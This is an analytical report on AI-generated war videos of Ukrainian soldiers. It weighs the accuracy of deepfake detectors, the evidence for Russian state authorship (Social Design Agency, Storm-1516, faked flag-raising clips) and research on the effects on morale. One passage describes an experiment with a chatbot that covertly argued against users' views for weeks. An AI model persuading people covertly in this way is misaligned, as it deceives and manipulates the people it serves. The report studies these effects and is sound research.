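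People and software also fail on different clips. In *Unmasking Illusions*, a 2024 study, five AI models outperformed 110 people on the same 40 videos. With newer clips, which does better depends on the generator. Shykula and colleagues' volunteers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine, while eight of the nine detectors did worse than a coin toss on them. On clips that LTX 2.3 generated from a real first frame, all nine detectors beat a coin toss, while the volunteers did about as well as guessing. It therefore makes sense to use both, though neither is reliable alone.

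Analysts cannot always tell. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of the cases its rapid response force analysed gave no reliable result, for reasons such as poor media quality.

### Mixed footage, reposts and scripts

Detection software has especial trouble with real footage that contains generated parts. Chandra and colleagues found that video detectors were 31% less accurate when only some of the faces in a video were fake, and 17.4% less accurate when the fake part wasn't a face. Many detectors are built on the assumption that a fake video is fake throughout and that the evidence will be in the face. BitMind's detector has a similar weakness with still images. It detected every image from two modern generators, but only 41% to 53% of those from four programs that fill in part of a picture.

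It is also unclear whether a video that is only partly AI-generated should count as synthetic. Chandra and colleagues counted an image as fake if any portion came from AI. This rule is reasonable for testing software, but under it a video could count as synthetic even though the dead men in it were real. A real soldier might also use AI to disguise his face or voice. For a finding on mixed footage to be useful, analysts have to specify which part is synthetic.

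Each time someone downloads, shrinks and reposts a clip, it may lose some of the traces that detectors need. In one test of face-swapped images, BitMind's AUROC fell from 93.6% to 85.5% after compression and to 79.9% after shrinking. Lin and colleagues found that further compression or blurring made little difference to most detectors, probably because the test material had already been through social media. Investigators should therefore test the earliest copy they can find.

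Chandra and colleagues found that audio detectors were 18% less accurate with background music and 7% less accurate on languages other than English. A Ukrainian voice over a sad song combines both problems, so it is close to the worst case for these detectors. None of the three newer tests measures audio detection separately.

Finally, a real person can read a false script. If an actor in a Ukrainian uniform does so on camera, even a perfect detector would correctly classify the video as real. Only checking his identity and his story could expose him.

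### How accurate is Sensity's own detector?

Sensity's product page advertises "98% accuracy on public datasets" but doesn't name the datasets or give separate rates for missed fakes and false alarms. A single accuracy figure can hide a high rate of one kind of error, as the program that calls everything fake shows. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, an audit of tests that use such datasets, also notes that detectors with good scores "routinely fail in the wild".

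Outsiders have tested Sensity's detector but haven't published its score. Sensity was one of the seven companies in Chandra and colleagues' test, and the researchers' contracts required them to keep the results anonymous. If Sensity entered a video model, it was right at most about 78% of the time. That was in December 2024, and the company may have improved its detector since. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) compared 36 image detectors in *VendorBench-100* and listed Sensity among those they had not evaluated. They noted that outsiders rarely verify the accuracy figures in vendors' marketing.

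In an older use of Sensity's software, researchers ran it on 975 profile photos from suspected fake LinkedIn accounts, and it rated 968 as AI-generated with more than 90% confidence, according to *Examining the Implications of Deepfakes for Election Integrity* (2024). This result doesn't show how accurate the software is, because measuring accuracy would require photos whose origin was already known. The photos were also portraits of a kind that GANs produce, which are much easier to detect than a synthetic video of a soldier in a trench.

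Sensity AI says that findings should be reproducible and explainable, and advises analysts against giving only a verdict of "fake" or "real". Its public summaries of the Ukraine videos don't meet that standard.

### What errors do to a large count

Even a good detector can produce a misleading total when most of the clips it screens are real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst screens 10,000 war clips, of which 500 are synthetic. The detector catches 90% of the synthetic clips and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It therefore flags 450 synthetic clips and 475 real ones, so only about 49% of the 925 flagged clips are synthetic.

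The table repeats the calculation for the same imaginary 10,000 clips with other error rates. The second row assumes that Sensity's 98% applies equally to real and synthetic clips, which the company doesn't claim. The last two rows use BitMind's results on videos from social media.

| Detector | Synthetic clips flagged | Real clips flagged | Total flagged | Share that is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
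| Invented example | 450 | 475 | 925 | 49% |
| 98% right on both kinds | 490 | 190 | 680 | 72% |
| BitMind, normal setting | 291 | 1,307 | 1,598 | 18% |
| BitMind, strict setting | 118 | 95 | 213 | 55% |

The true number is 500 in every row, but the software's count ranges from 213 to 1,598. The setting alone can therefore make a large count made by software much too high or much too low. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) notes that a detector can do well in tests and still be of limited use if its threshold is badly chosen.

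If the error rates are known, a reader can correct the count:

true number ≈ (clips flagged − false-alarm rate × clips screened) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the invented example, this gives (925 − 0.05 × 10,000) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 500. The correction works only if someone has measured both rates on similar clips. Sensity's public summaries don't give these rates or the number of clips it screened, so nobody can apply the formula to its figure of more than 1,000.

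How Sensity collected its clips may matter more than how good its detector is. If it started with clips that already looked suspicious, such as videos of crying soldiers from accounts known to post fakes, false alarms would be a much smaller problem. If half of 2,000 such clips were synthetic, the detector from the invented example would flag 950, and 95% of those would be synthetic. If Sensity instead ran its software over a broad sample of war footage, a large share of the thousand could be real. Copies could make this worse, because a detector that wrongly flags one popular clip may also wrongly flag 200 reposts of it.

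A fairly easy check would be to pick 100 of the flagged clips at random and have people investigate them by hand, searching for the original footage where possible. If they could determine whether nearly all of the clips were synthetic, the check would show the share of false alarms to within about ten percentage points.

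## Who makes the videos, and is the Russian state behind them?

The Russian state almost certainly pays people to make deepfakes against Ukraine. Leaked documents describe a contractor that does this for the Presidential Administration, Vladimir Putin's executive office. It is much less certain that this contractor, or anyone else working for the state, made the videos of invented soldiers that Sensity AI collected. Some may come from volunteers who support the war, or from people who just want views.

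### Four claims that sound alike

*Attribution* means establishing who made or ordered a piece of content. Someone who says Russia is behind a video could mean that it serves Russian aims, that Russian channels spread it, that Russians made it, or that the Russian state ordered it. Suppose a Belarusian student generates a video of a crying soldier as a joke, and a Russian war blogger reposts it to half a million followers. The video serves Russian aims and a Russian channel spread it, but no Russian made it and nobody ordered it.

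| Claim | What would show it | What Sensity's public summaries offer |
|---|---|---|
| The video serves Russian aims | Its message, compared with what Russia wants | A long argument, covering all three audiences |
| Russian channels spread it | Reposts, with dates and account names | A general description of the route, without a list of posts |
| Russians made it | The original upload, account records, working files or an identified maker | No named maker |
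| The Russian state ordered it | Instructions, payments or testimony from someone involved | No evidence of an order |

Sensity AI is fairly careful about saying who is behind the videos. It says in its summary on cognitive warfare that cheap tools help both state-sponsored and non-state actors. In its account of the three audiences, it describes the "intent" behind each group of videos but never says whose intent it is. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien write that "Moscow is using" the videos, but they don't attribute that claim to Sensity AI.

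Sensity also found the faces of Russian "actors" on Ukrainian soldiers, but this is weak evidence that Russians made the videos, because a face only shows whose pictures the maker had. One of the faces on the TikTok account @fantomoko belongs to a critic of Putin in New York, who says he had nothing to do with it. The literal translations from Russian in the fake Polish soldiers' speech are better evidence, but they only suggest that the maker speaks Russian, and millions of Russian speakers live outside Russia.

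The Center goes further than Sensity. In its April statement, relayed by Ukrinform, it treats the videos as Russia's and explains what Russia wants from them. Ukrainian officials also call the campaign "coordinated", according to the Kyiv Post. The Center used similar terms in December 2025 about another batch of TikTok videos of AI-generated soldiers, and said their main goal was to put psychological pressure on troops, RBC-Ukraine reported. The Center may have intelligence it can't publish, but the research it cited in April doesn't identify who made the videos.

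State involvement also comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no answer about Russia's responsibility would leave out. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (a research centre in Riga) and Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications have published an attribution framework with grades such as "state-encouraged", "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated". These correspond roughly to a government praising volunteers, giving them themes and money, and telling them what to post and when.

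### The Kremlin's contractor

The best evidence of state direction comes from the internal messages of the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that works for the Kremlin. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, uses hacked correspondence between the agency's staff and the Presidential Administration. Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief, and Ilya Gambashidze, who heads the agency, set up a team in 2022 to promote Russian messages abroad while hiding their source. Western researchers call its operation Doppelgänger because it published false stories on copies of real news sites. Hundreds of people work on it, including Foreign Ministry staff. Its designers make deepfakes, and other employees use AI to find the subjects that divide each country most.

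The campaign against Ukraine began in early 2023 under the code name "Uganda", according to Texty's summary of the investigation, *Як працює російська мережа фейків Doppelgänger для дискредитації України*. Alexander Kharichev, another Kremlin official, oversaw it. It had four tasks:

- discredit Ukraine's military and political leadership
- split the country's elites
- demoralise the armed forces
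- disorganise the population

Kiriyenko set these tasks himself, according to the Ukrainian news site Gordon. Two of them closely match Sensity's framework, which has a step for attacks on commanders and several for spreading despair among soldiers. Sensity had to infer such aims from finished videos, but a senior official had written these down as instructions three years before its report.

The methods match too. The agency has an internal guide to making fakes, which it calls "augmented reality". The guide covers face swaps, new voice-overs read from a script, computer graphics added to real footage, green screens, and staged scenes with actors. Crews filmed these scenes abroad or in Russia, using props to imitate Germany, Italy or Britain. The agency also made a deepfake that placed Germany's military attaché at the parade in Moscow, as Dekoder's *„Nuklearpsychose erzeugen“* (2026) reports.

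Other evidence supports this. An earlier leak, described by UNITED24 Media, included a task to demoralise Ukraine's army by forging an order from its commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi. Recorded Future's *"Operation Undercut" Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA's Influence Operations* (2024) linked the agency to AI-enhanced videos against Ukraine's leaders, aimed at viewers in Ukraine, Europe and the United States. The US government stated in a 2024 court filing that the agency and other companies worked "under the direction and control" of Putin's administration, Kiriyenko in particular. That filing predates the 2026 leaks, so the case for Kremlin control doesn't depend on them.

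The best-documented video is a June 2025 clip, made to look like a report by the Saudi-based channel Al Arabiya, which claimed that Zelensky had bought his mother a $3.2 million home in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes an internal Social Design Agency report on the clip, dated five days after the upload. According to the report, 19 "project contractors" abroad shared the claim and drew more than 10 million views. The agency estimated that the story could have reached 86 million. It also recorded that Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation had debunked the clip.

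This is close to the evidence needed to show that the Russian state ordered a video: a named video, a contractor with known ties to the Kremlin, and an internal document about distribution. No comparable document is public for the videos of the crying conscript or the surrenders near Pokrovsk.

As a contractor, the agency also had reason to exaggerate its success in its reports. Gambashidze told the Presidential Administration that Doppelgänger had become the only way to influence the Western public without being labelled Russian propaganda. Dekoder notes that it is unclear how much of this was self-promotion. The Insider concluded that the team failed more often than it succeeded.

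The agency may have exaggerated its role in some campaigns as well as its figures. For instance, it kept a folder of press coverage about "Zelensky's yacht", an invented story from late 2023, and prepared it for the Presidential Administration as an account of Doppelgänger's work. But the story also appeared on DC Weekly, a website founded by John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine who lives in Russia and whom other investigators connect with a different network, Storm-1516. The folder alone doesn't show whether the two networks worked together or the agency took some of the credit for someone else's success.

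The documents are also older than most of the well-known videos. The agency's slides on the results of its Ukrainian campaign date from mid-2024, before Sora 2 existed and over a year before the wave of Sora clips. The leak shows that a state contractor had the motive, staff and methods to make videos like the ones Sensity found. That makes it more plausible that the agency made some of them, but plenty of other people had the same tools by late 2025.

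Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service has released further documents. Kohanets reports in *Kremlin Orders Disinformation Push After Spring Offensive Stalls, Ukraine's Intelligence Unveils* that on 20 May 2026 the service said the Russian Presidential Administration had ordered intelligence agencies, the Foreign Ministry and state media to start a coordinated disinformation campaign after Russia's spring offensive failed. This fits the pattern of Kremlin direction, but the evidence comes from one side's intelligence service, and an order issued after the offensive failed can't explain videos Sensity had collected by April.

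### What is Storm-1516?

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian network that spreads invented scandals. Microsoft uses "Storm" and a number to name groups that it tracks but hasn't yet fully identified. Microsoft counted more than 1,000 AI-generated videos from this network in early 2026.

The Ukrainian Week describes a typical operation in three steps. First, a supposed whistle-blower or citizen journalist posts a video on a new channel. Websites that pose as independent outlets then report its accusation. Finally, Russian officials, émigrés and sympathisers share those reports, and by then most readers can't tell where the story began. Many of the whistle-blowers are played by Russian actors, most of whom work in St Petersburg, in roles such as a "Hungarian citizen" or an "American veteran". Some of the whistle-blowers have AI-generated faces.

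Researchers tie the network to Russia in several ways:

- Money. Bloomberg, citing Ukrainian intelligence, reported that Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, paid for the network's servers and for the AI tools behind its videos.
- Contacts. The same investigation named a GRU officer, Yuri Khoroshenkiy, as the link between the network and a hacker group called Ember Bear.
- People. Dougan supported the network. The EU put him under sanctions in December 2025 for running fake websites, and in the same month Russia gave him a state medal, ostensibly for his "fight in the information war".
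- History. Vlahčević Lisinski (2026), in *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine*, links the network to the Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" of the late Wagner chief Yevgeny Prigozhin.

The payments would be the strongest evidence, because they would show that the state made the work possible. But the claim that Russia made them comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an obvious interest in implicating Russia. The medal is weaker evidence but easier to trust, because Russia awarded it openly. It shows that the state approves of Dougan's work, but Russia could have given it to a volunteer it never instructed.

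These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since the GRU could have started sponsoring people who once worked for Prigozhin. But they show that investigators can be confident the Russian state is involved before they agree on which office is responsible. Doppelgänger is similar, as the leaks link it to the Presidential Administration, while the German newsroom Correctiv traced it to the Defence Ministry in 2024.

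Storm-1516 produces a good share of Russia's covert propaganda. In 2025 NewsGuard counted 24 large false stories from the network, compared with 15 from the state outlets RT and Sputnik combined, according to the Odessa Journal. So a state no longer needs its own broadcasters to spread lies about Ukraine.

Still, the network is a poor match for the videos of soldiers. Its stories usually accuse a named person of something specific, such as buying a yacht. In Petro Gordon (2026), *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections*, Molfar analyst Yuliia Dukach describes its main strength as deepfakes that discredit celebrities and politicians. A video of a crying conscript accuses no one by name, shows no leaked document and doesn't need a fake newspaper to report on it. Storm-1516 could have made such clips as a sideline, but their style doesn't suggest it.

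Its stories do follow a route like the one Sensity describes, from a new account to friendly websites. This is weak evidence of a common author, because pro-Russian sites look for material that suits them, and a stranger's clip could spread the same way without any help.

### The flag-raising videos

The clearest evidence for looser state involvement comes from videos of Russian soldiers raising flags in villages. The Institute for the Study of War found at least 35 suspected fakes, with 8 appearing in June 2026, 13 in July and 14 in August. Detection software confirmed at least ten of them. Ukraine still held most of the villages shown at the end of August.

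The institute argues that the videos are a "grassroots effort" by bloggers and some units, mainly because these groups had a reason to fake success. A blogger called Voin DV, for example, credited the 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade with capturing seven settlements more than ten kilometres beyond the Russian front line. According to a Ukrainian military observer, the brigade's superiors had investigated it in March and found that it had exaggerated earlier gains. With AI, the brigade could now make videos to support false reports.

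In the best-known case, the blogger Divgen posted footage on 27 July of an oversized Russian soldier with a flag outside Bilyi Kolodyaz and credited the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment. Three days later, a Russian source claimed that General Yevgeny Nikiforov had dismissed the regiment's commander and one of its battalion commanders over the clip. Another blogger suggested that the original footage came from a private chat used by the unit's commander and that someone later altered it.

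If the report is true, it is evidence against a central order to fake such videos, since generals don't usually dismiss officers for following orders, though they might dismiss them for getting caught. NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that the Defence Ministry announced the "liberation" of Bilyi Kolodyaz a week after Divgen's post, while Ukraine's General Staff placed Russian troops ten kilometres away. The ministry claimed the village even though the command had reportedly punished the fake, which makes the reported punishment harder to interpret.

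The institute nevertheless sees the way Russian sources use the footage as a deliberate campaign. The ministry and some units' official channels posted suspected clips themselves. On 27 August the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, announced the capture of Pyskunivka, and the software flagged several scenes supposedly showing Russian soldiers there. On 3 July Putin held a staged meeting about successes in Kostyantynivka. At least four suspected or confirmed fakes from the town appeared that day and the next. On 4 July Putin emphasised the town's capture in a call with President Trump, according to Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov.

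Four clips in two days are more than chance would explain. If the 35 videos had appeared at random over the 91 days of the study, a given two-day period would have had less than a 1% chance of containing four or more. But bloggers didn't need to coordinate, because they could each have picked Kostyantynivka from the news.

The videos can be both a grassroots effort and a deliberate campaign because different people make and use them. A regiment that has missed a deadline wants to look successful, and a blogger wants an exclusive. The ministry wants pictures for a victory the leadership has already announced, so it can repost whatever arrives. A newspaper editor who prints only flattering letters is also running a campaign, even though the editor didn't write them. Daniel Mealie, who leads the institute's geospatial team, similarly told the Financial Times that individual units start the fakes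 and that the videos form part of a broader effort to make a Russian victory look inevitable.

The ministry may not always know that a clip is fake. One of the newspaper's sources described how a false claim moves up from a colonel to a general, then to the General Staff and finally to Putin, gaining authority on the way. An official at the end of that chain might believe the footage, and so promote the message of inevitable victory on purpose without knowingly using a forgery. This excuse is hard to accept for some clips, such as one from Dobropillya that the ministry circulated. The flag in it suddenly shifts, as if its opposite edge were now attached to the pole, and the head of the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team said that someone had fabricated the fragment "without question".

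Russia's official conduct has stayed inconsistent. On 5 December the military analyst Rob Lee reported that the command had removed another regimental commander, near Dobropillya, over AI-altered videos of advances that never happened. The institute couldn't tell whether this was the start of a reform or an isolated case, according to NV's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026). The videos also no longer show only flags. On 15 November a blogger posted a clip said to show an artillery strike in Druzhkivka by the 3rd Army Corps, which had already featured in suspected fakes, according to Katola's *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (2026).

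None of this identifies who made the videos of crying soldiers. The flag videos contain real footage of villages near the front, so soldiers and well-connected bloggers are natural suspects. But a video of a man weeping in the back of a truck can be generated from a prompt alone, by someone with no access to the front. The flag videos still show that the Russian state can benefit from AI fakes, and spread them, without commissioning them.

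### Could it be about money?

War videos attract huge audiences, and platforms share advertising money with the people who post popular videos. Someone with no interest in Ukraine could therefore make the same clips as a propagandist, just to earn money.

DFRLab's study of AI-run YouTube channels is the most detailed evidence for this. The study covers 26 channels in English and Russian with nearly two million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views. The channels published near-identical videos and used similar names and thumbnails, and eight of them stopped and resumed posting at the same times. One had left a chatbot's suggestions for further edits in its video descriptions.

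Several of the channels also changed subject together. They covered mainly Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then turned to Ukraine, and some later moved on to Iran. DFRLab thought this was consistent with testing which wars draw the most viewers. A propaganda office with a fixed enemy would have less reason to switch. However, the Kremlin is interested in all of these places, and RFE/RL's leak includes an apparent Social Design Agency plan for Armenia's 2026 election.

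DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos but couldn't determine whether the channels' owners received any of the revenue, and it didn't attribute the channels to a state. At an assumed 50 cents per thousand views, 1.8 billion views would bring in $900,000. That is probably too high for the AI-made videos, because one channel accounts for over a billion of the views, and an older channel's lifetime total can include videos published before it turned to AI.

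The study shows that coordination doesn't prove a political motive. Shared scripts, simultaneous posting and dozens of linked channels would look like an influence operation to most investigators, but an efficient business would use them too.

The videos of crying soldiers are harder to explain by profit. TikTok's main programme for paying creators requires videos longer than a minute, and most of these clips last only seconds. Their makers could still make money by building up accounts to sell, or by sending viewers to other sites. The accounts that post crying American soldiers ask for followers, which suggests that some people find the format worthwhile. NBC could not establish who made the Sora clips it collected, so profit and politics both remain possible motives.

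Inflated view counts might help distinguish the two motives. Bloomberg found signs of them on videos from another Russian operation, Matryoshka, before the 2026 American midterms, according to Gordon. Paying to make a video look popular suggests a motive other than advertising revenue, especially if the video never gains many real viewers. This isn't conclusive, because a business might also buy the first few hundred views to get a clip recommended.

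People can also make videos for profit at the state's direction. The Social Design Agency is a company, and its 19 "project contractors" may have had commercial reasons to share the apartment story. A freelancer paid to make a video of a weeping soldier might not know who the final client is. Evidence that someone made a clip for money would therefore not show where the money came from.

### How much of the April claim is attributed?

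Some claims in the Center's April statement are much better supported than others. The best supported is that pro-Russian bloggers and websites spread this kind of material, which anyone can check by looking at their posts. There is also good evidence that the Russian state tries to demoralise Ukrainian soldiers and uses deepfakes against Ukraine. Most of that evidence comes from the leaks, though, and The Insider published the instructions for the Ukrainian campaign six months after the Center's statement.

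Russia probably made many of the more than 1,000 videos, but this is an inference from their content and from who benefits. Russian state contractors make such material, the videos are about Russia's war, and few other groups have as strong a reason to want Ukrainians to surrender. Others could plausibly have made some of the videos, though, so attributing all of them to Russia would require evidence about individual clips.

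The claim that the videos form a single coordinated system has less support. Doppelgänger and Storm-1516 are organised operations, but no public evidence ties Sensity's collection to either of them. Sensity attributes the videos' spread more to platforms than to central coordination.

The Center's claim that Russia's "ultimate goal" is information chaos is the most speculative part. Information chaos isn't among the four tasks that Kiriyenko reportedly set for the Ukrainian campaign. The closest is to "disorganise the population", which doesn't require people to stop believing what they see on video.

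## Do the videos change morale, opinion or trust in real evidence?

No published study has measured how these videos affect the people who watch them. Experiments with other deepfakes suggest that a fake video can influence viewers even when they know it is fake, although the harm can fade within days. Ukrainian polls show morale rising and falling during 2026, with no steady decline. There is some direct evidence that fear of fakes leads people to reject real footage, but most of that evidence comes from the first months of the war or from experiments outside Ukraine.

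### Two different effects

Sensity AI theorizes that repetition slowly tires people and makes them doubt. It says analysts must evaluate both "tactical" outcomes, such as soldiers' near-term performance, and "strategic" ones, such as political will and alliance unity, but in its public summaries it only infers these effects from the videos' content. According to Ukrinform, the Center fears that people will dismiss any truth as a deepfake, but it gave no figures on how far this has happened.

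If Sensity is right, Ukrainians who see many of the videos should become more tired or distrustful than similar Ukrainians who see few. If the Center is right, people should reject authentic videos they would once have accepted. View counts can't confirm either prediction, because someone can watch a whole clip and be unmoved, amused or angry at Russia.

### Can a video influence people who know it is fake?

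Sensity's theory is that the videos work even when viewers don't believe them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether this is possible in three experiments with 673 people in total. In the first two, Americans watched a fictional local official admit to taking a bribe, in what looked like secret footage from a bar. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat.

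In the second and third experiments, some people saw an actor's real performance and others saw a deepfake with the same script. Some first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. In the second experiment, others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist, and a control group saw a version of the bribe video in which slot machine noise covered the confession. The table shows how many people in each group judged the speaker guilty and cited the video as a reason.

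| Video and warning | Bribe (second experiment) | Eating meat (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Fake, general warning | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Fake, specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real, general warning | 82.1% | Not tested |
| Real, wrongly labelled a deepfake | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Confession inaudible | 10.4% | Not tested |

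The specific warning removed about half of the fake bribe video's influence. Some of the remaining influence came from participants who didn't believe the warning. But even among those who accepted that the video was fake, between 45% and 54% still relied on it, depending on the experiment.

These results may overstate the problem. The official was fictional, so participants may have judged him as they would a film character, who can be guilty in the story even though an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Ukraine's army is real, so a viewer who learns that a soldier in a video is fake can check other sources to find out how the war is going.

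Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a deepfake that more closely resembles the videos of invented soldiers. In a podcast interview, an unknown woman says she saw a local politician cause a hit-and-run crash, much as an unknown soldier accuses his commanders. In the first experiment, 1,250 people in Britain read about the crash, and about four-fifths of them then watched the deepfake. Those who watched it were more likely to blame the politician than those who had only read about the crash, even if they were warned first, although the warning weakened the effect considerably.

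The researchers also varied the woman's accent. British viewers found her more reliable and less likely to be fake with an Indian accent than with a British one, the opposite of what the researchers expected. One possible reason is that people notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when they know the accent well. If that is right, a synthetic Ukrainian voice would convince foreigners more easily than Ukrainians. People outside Ukraine did watch many of the clips of crying soldiers.

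### Does repetition wear people down?

Psychologists have often found that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have come across it before. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested whether this also applies to deepfakes. They questioned more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021. Some saw a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, or of the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants.

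Most viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches, yet thought worse of the politicians afterwards. Seeing the video twice didn't make it more believable, but it further damaged Pelosi's reputation among Americans. Fact-checks lowered belief further but didn't repair either politician's reputation. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. The deepfakes also didn't change broader political views. Americans who watched the Pelosi video didn't become more sympathetic to the riot.

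This gives Sensity's theory some support, because the videos did harm even when viewers didn't believe them, and repeated viewing made the harm worse in one country. But the harm was short-lived, so it would build up over months only if people saw new clips before the effect of earlier ones wore off. However, two viewings in a week are a weak test of a theory about constant exposure.

The politicians' own supporters changed their opinions most, since their opponents already thought badly of them. A fake could similarly do more damage to an army that nearly everyone trusts, because the army has more trust to lose.

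*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested repeated persuasion by a chatbot over a longer period. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

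Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people to listen to its arguments.

### How far do the chatbot results apply to short videos?

As with the soldier videos, people came across the covert chatbot's message repeatedly over weeks while doing something else. Its tiny effect therefore counts against the idea that repetition alone wears people down. However, the message was about an economic policy, which is much less emotional than a man begging for his life. How often people saw it also depended on how often they raised the subject, whereas TikTok can show users one crying soldier after another whether or not they ask about the war.

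The 21 points from the open conversation are much weaker evidence about videos, which can't answer a viewer's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes much of AI's advantage over human persuaders to the amount of information it supplies quickly, and a ten-second video of a soldier crying supplies hardly any.

Messages without dialogue can still persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with two AI models shifted opinion by 2.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than fixed messages from the same models, or 41% and 52% more. The fixed messages must therefore have shifted it by about seven points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with one of the models remained. But the participants had agreed to read a political argument, while most TikTok users can swipe away after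 a second.

The soldier videos are more like campaign advertisements than chatbots, since they are short and viewers can't reply. In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). If the videos work roughly like advertisements, they should have a smaller effect than a chatbot conversation.

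Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The chatbot studies mostly concern persuasion, but a video of a fake soldier is manipulation. The deepfake experiments are therefore a better guide to the effect such a video might have, even though they are smaller.

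Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI persuasion has had little visible effect outside experiments. One of his examples is OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, which rated five of them on the Breakout Scale, a one-to-six measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above two, and many of the operations replied to their own posts because nobody else did.

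The soldier videos spread further than OpenAI's early cases, which are therefore a poor guide to how far such videos can spread. Strangers copied the clip of the crying conscript onto several platforms in a dozen languages, so it would probably score at least three on the scale. OpenAI's cases also don't show how well the videos persuade, because the scale measures spread, and a clip can spread widely without changing anyone's mind.

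### What Ukrainian polls show

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) regularly asks Ukrainians how much longer they are ready to endure the war. *KIIS poll* (Kravchenko) reports the result for December 2025, and *62% готові терпіти війну стільки, скільки буде необхідно* (Первак) reports the one for September 2026. Two press releases by Grushetskyi, the institute's executive director, give the later figures. *Russian strikes on Ukraine, Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries* covers October, and *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* covers the most recent survey.

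| Survey | Ready to endure as long as necessary |
|---|---|
| 26 November to 13 December 2025 | 63% |
| September 2026 | 62% |
| 16 to 25 October 2026 | 63% |
| 21 November to 2 December 2026 | 55% |

The first survey took place just after the wave of Sora clips about Pokrovsk. The figure was the same ten months later, after the videos of fake street interviews, AI-generated children and an invented rabbi.

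The share of people ready to endure as long as necessary changed in between. In April 2026, when the Center made its announcement, it was only 46% to 49% in the west, the centre and north, the south and the lower Dnipro region, and 61% in Kyiv. By July and August, these figures had risen by 6 to 16 points. During that time, three clips that Hromadske investigated drew about 1.9 million views in total. If the videos lowered morale in those months, other influences raised it by more.

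Sampling error could explain a difference of about six points between the last two surveys, but the fall to 55% in the latest one is larger than that. Grushetskyi suggests that Russian attacks on civilians, politics at home and abroad, and the start of winter with its power cuts may be responsible. Most of the people who left the "as long as necessary" group didn't choose a shorter period, and the share who couldn't answer rose from 11–13% to 18%. Sensity's theory would predict growing uncertainty, but a winter without heating could also cause it.

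The same survey provides a rough check on the Center's claim that the videos encourage civilians to accept Russian conditions. It asked whether Ukraine should withdraw from the parts of Donbas it still holds in exchange for Western security guarantees. In October, 61% rejected this outright. A month later, readiness to endure had fallen, but the figure was still 61%, so people had not become more willing to give Russia what it wants.

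Ukrainians' trust in the army has stayed very high. KIIS found that 96% trusted the armed forces in late 2023, according to Bukvy's *Almost 60% Ukrainians trust both Zelensky and Zaluzhnyi*. The Razumkov Centre, another Ukrainian pollster, found 92% in November 2025, UNN reports. This doesn't establish a decline, because two pollsters may get slightly different answers even when morale hasn't changed. A Razumkov survey for the Kyiv Security Forum in early 2026 found that trust in the institutions that defend the country had remained very high for three years. *A grim reality and a brighter future* (2026), a commentary from the Warsaw research institute OSW, cites a survey in which 77% of respondents thought that Ukraine could keep defending itself effectively.

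Trust in the president moves much more. It had fallen from 61% to 53% by late January 2026, according to OSW. Бондаренко (2026) reports in *З 62% до 54%* that it was 62% by March and had dropped to 54% by September. These figures fell, rose and fell again within nine months, whereas a slow build-up of fatigue should produce a gradual decline.

None of this proves that the videos have no effect, because an ordinary poll can't detect a small one. If a fifth of Ukrainian adults regularly saw the videos, and this lowered the share of them willing to endure the war by five points, the national figure would fall by one point. KIIS surveys about 1,000 people at a time, with a margin of error of four points or more. To detect a one-point change reliably, it would have to question more than 30,000 people in each of two surveys, and it still wouldn't know what caused the change.

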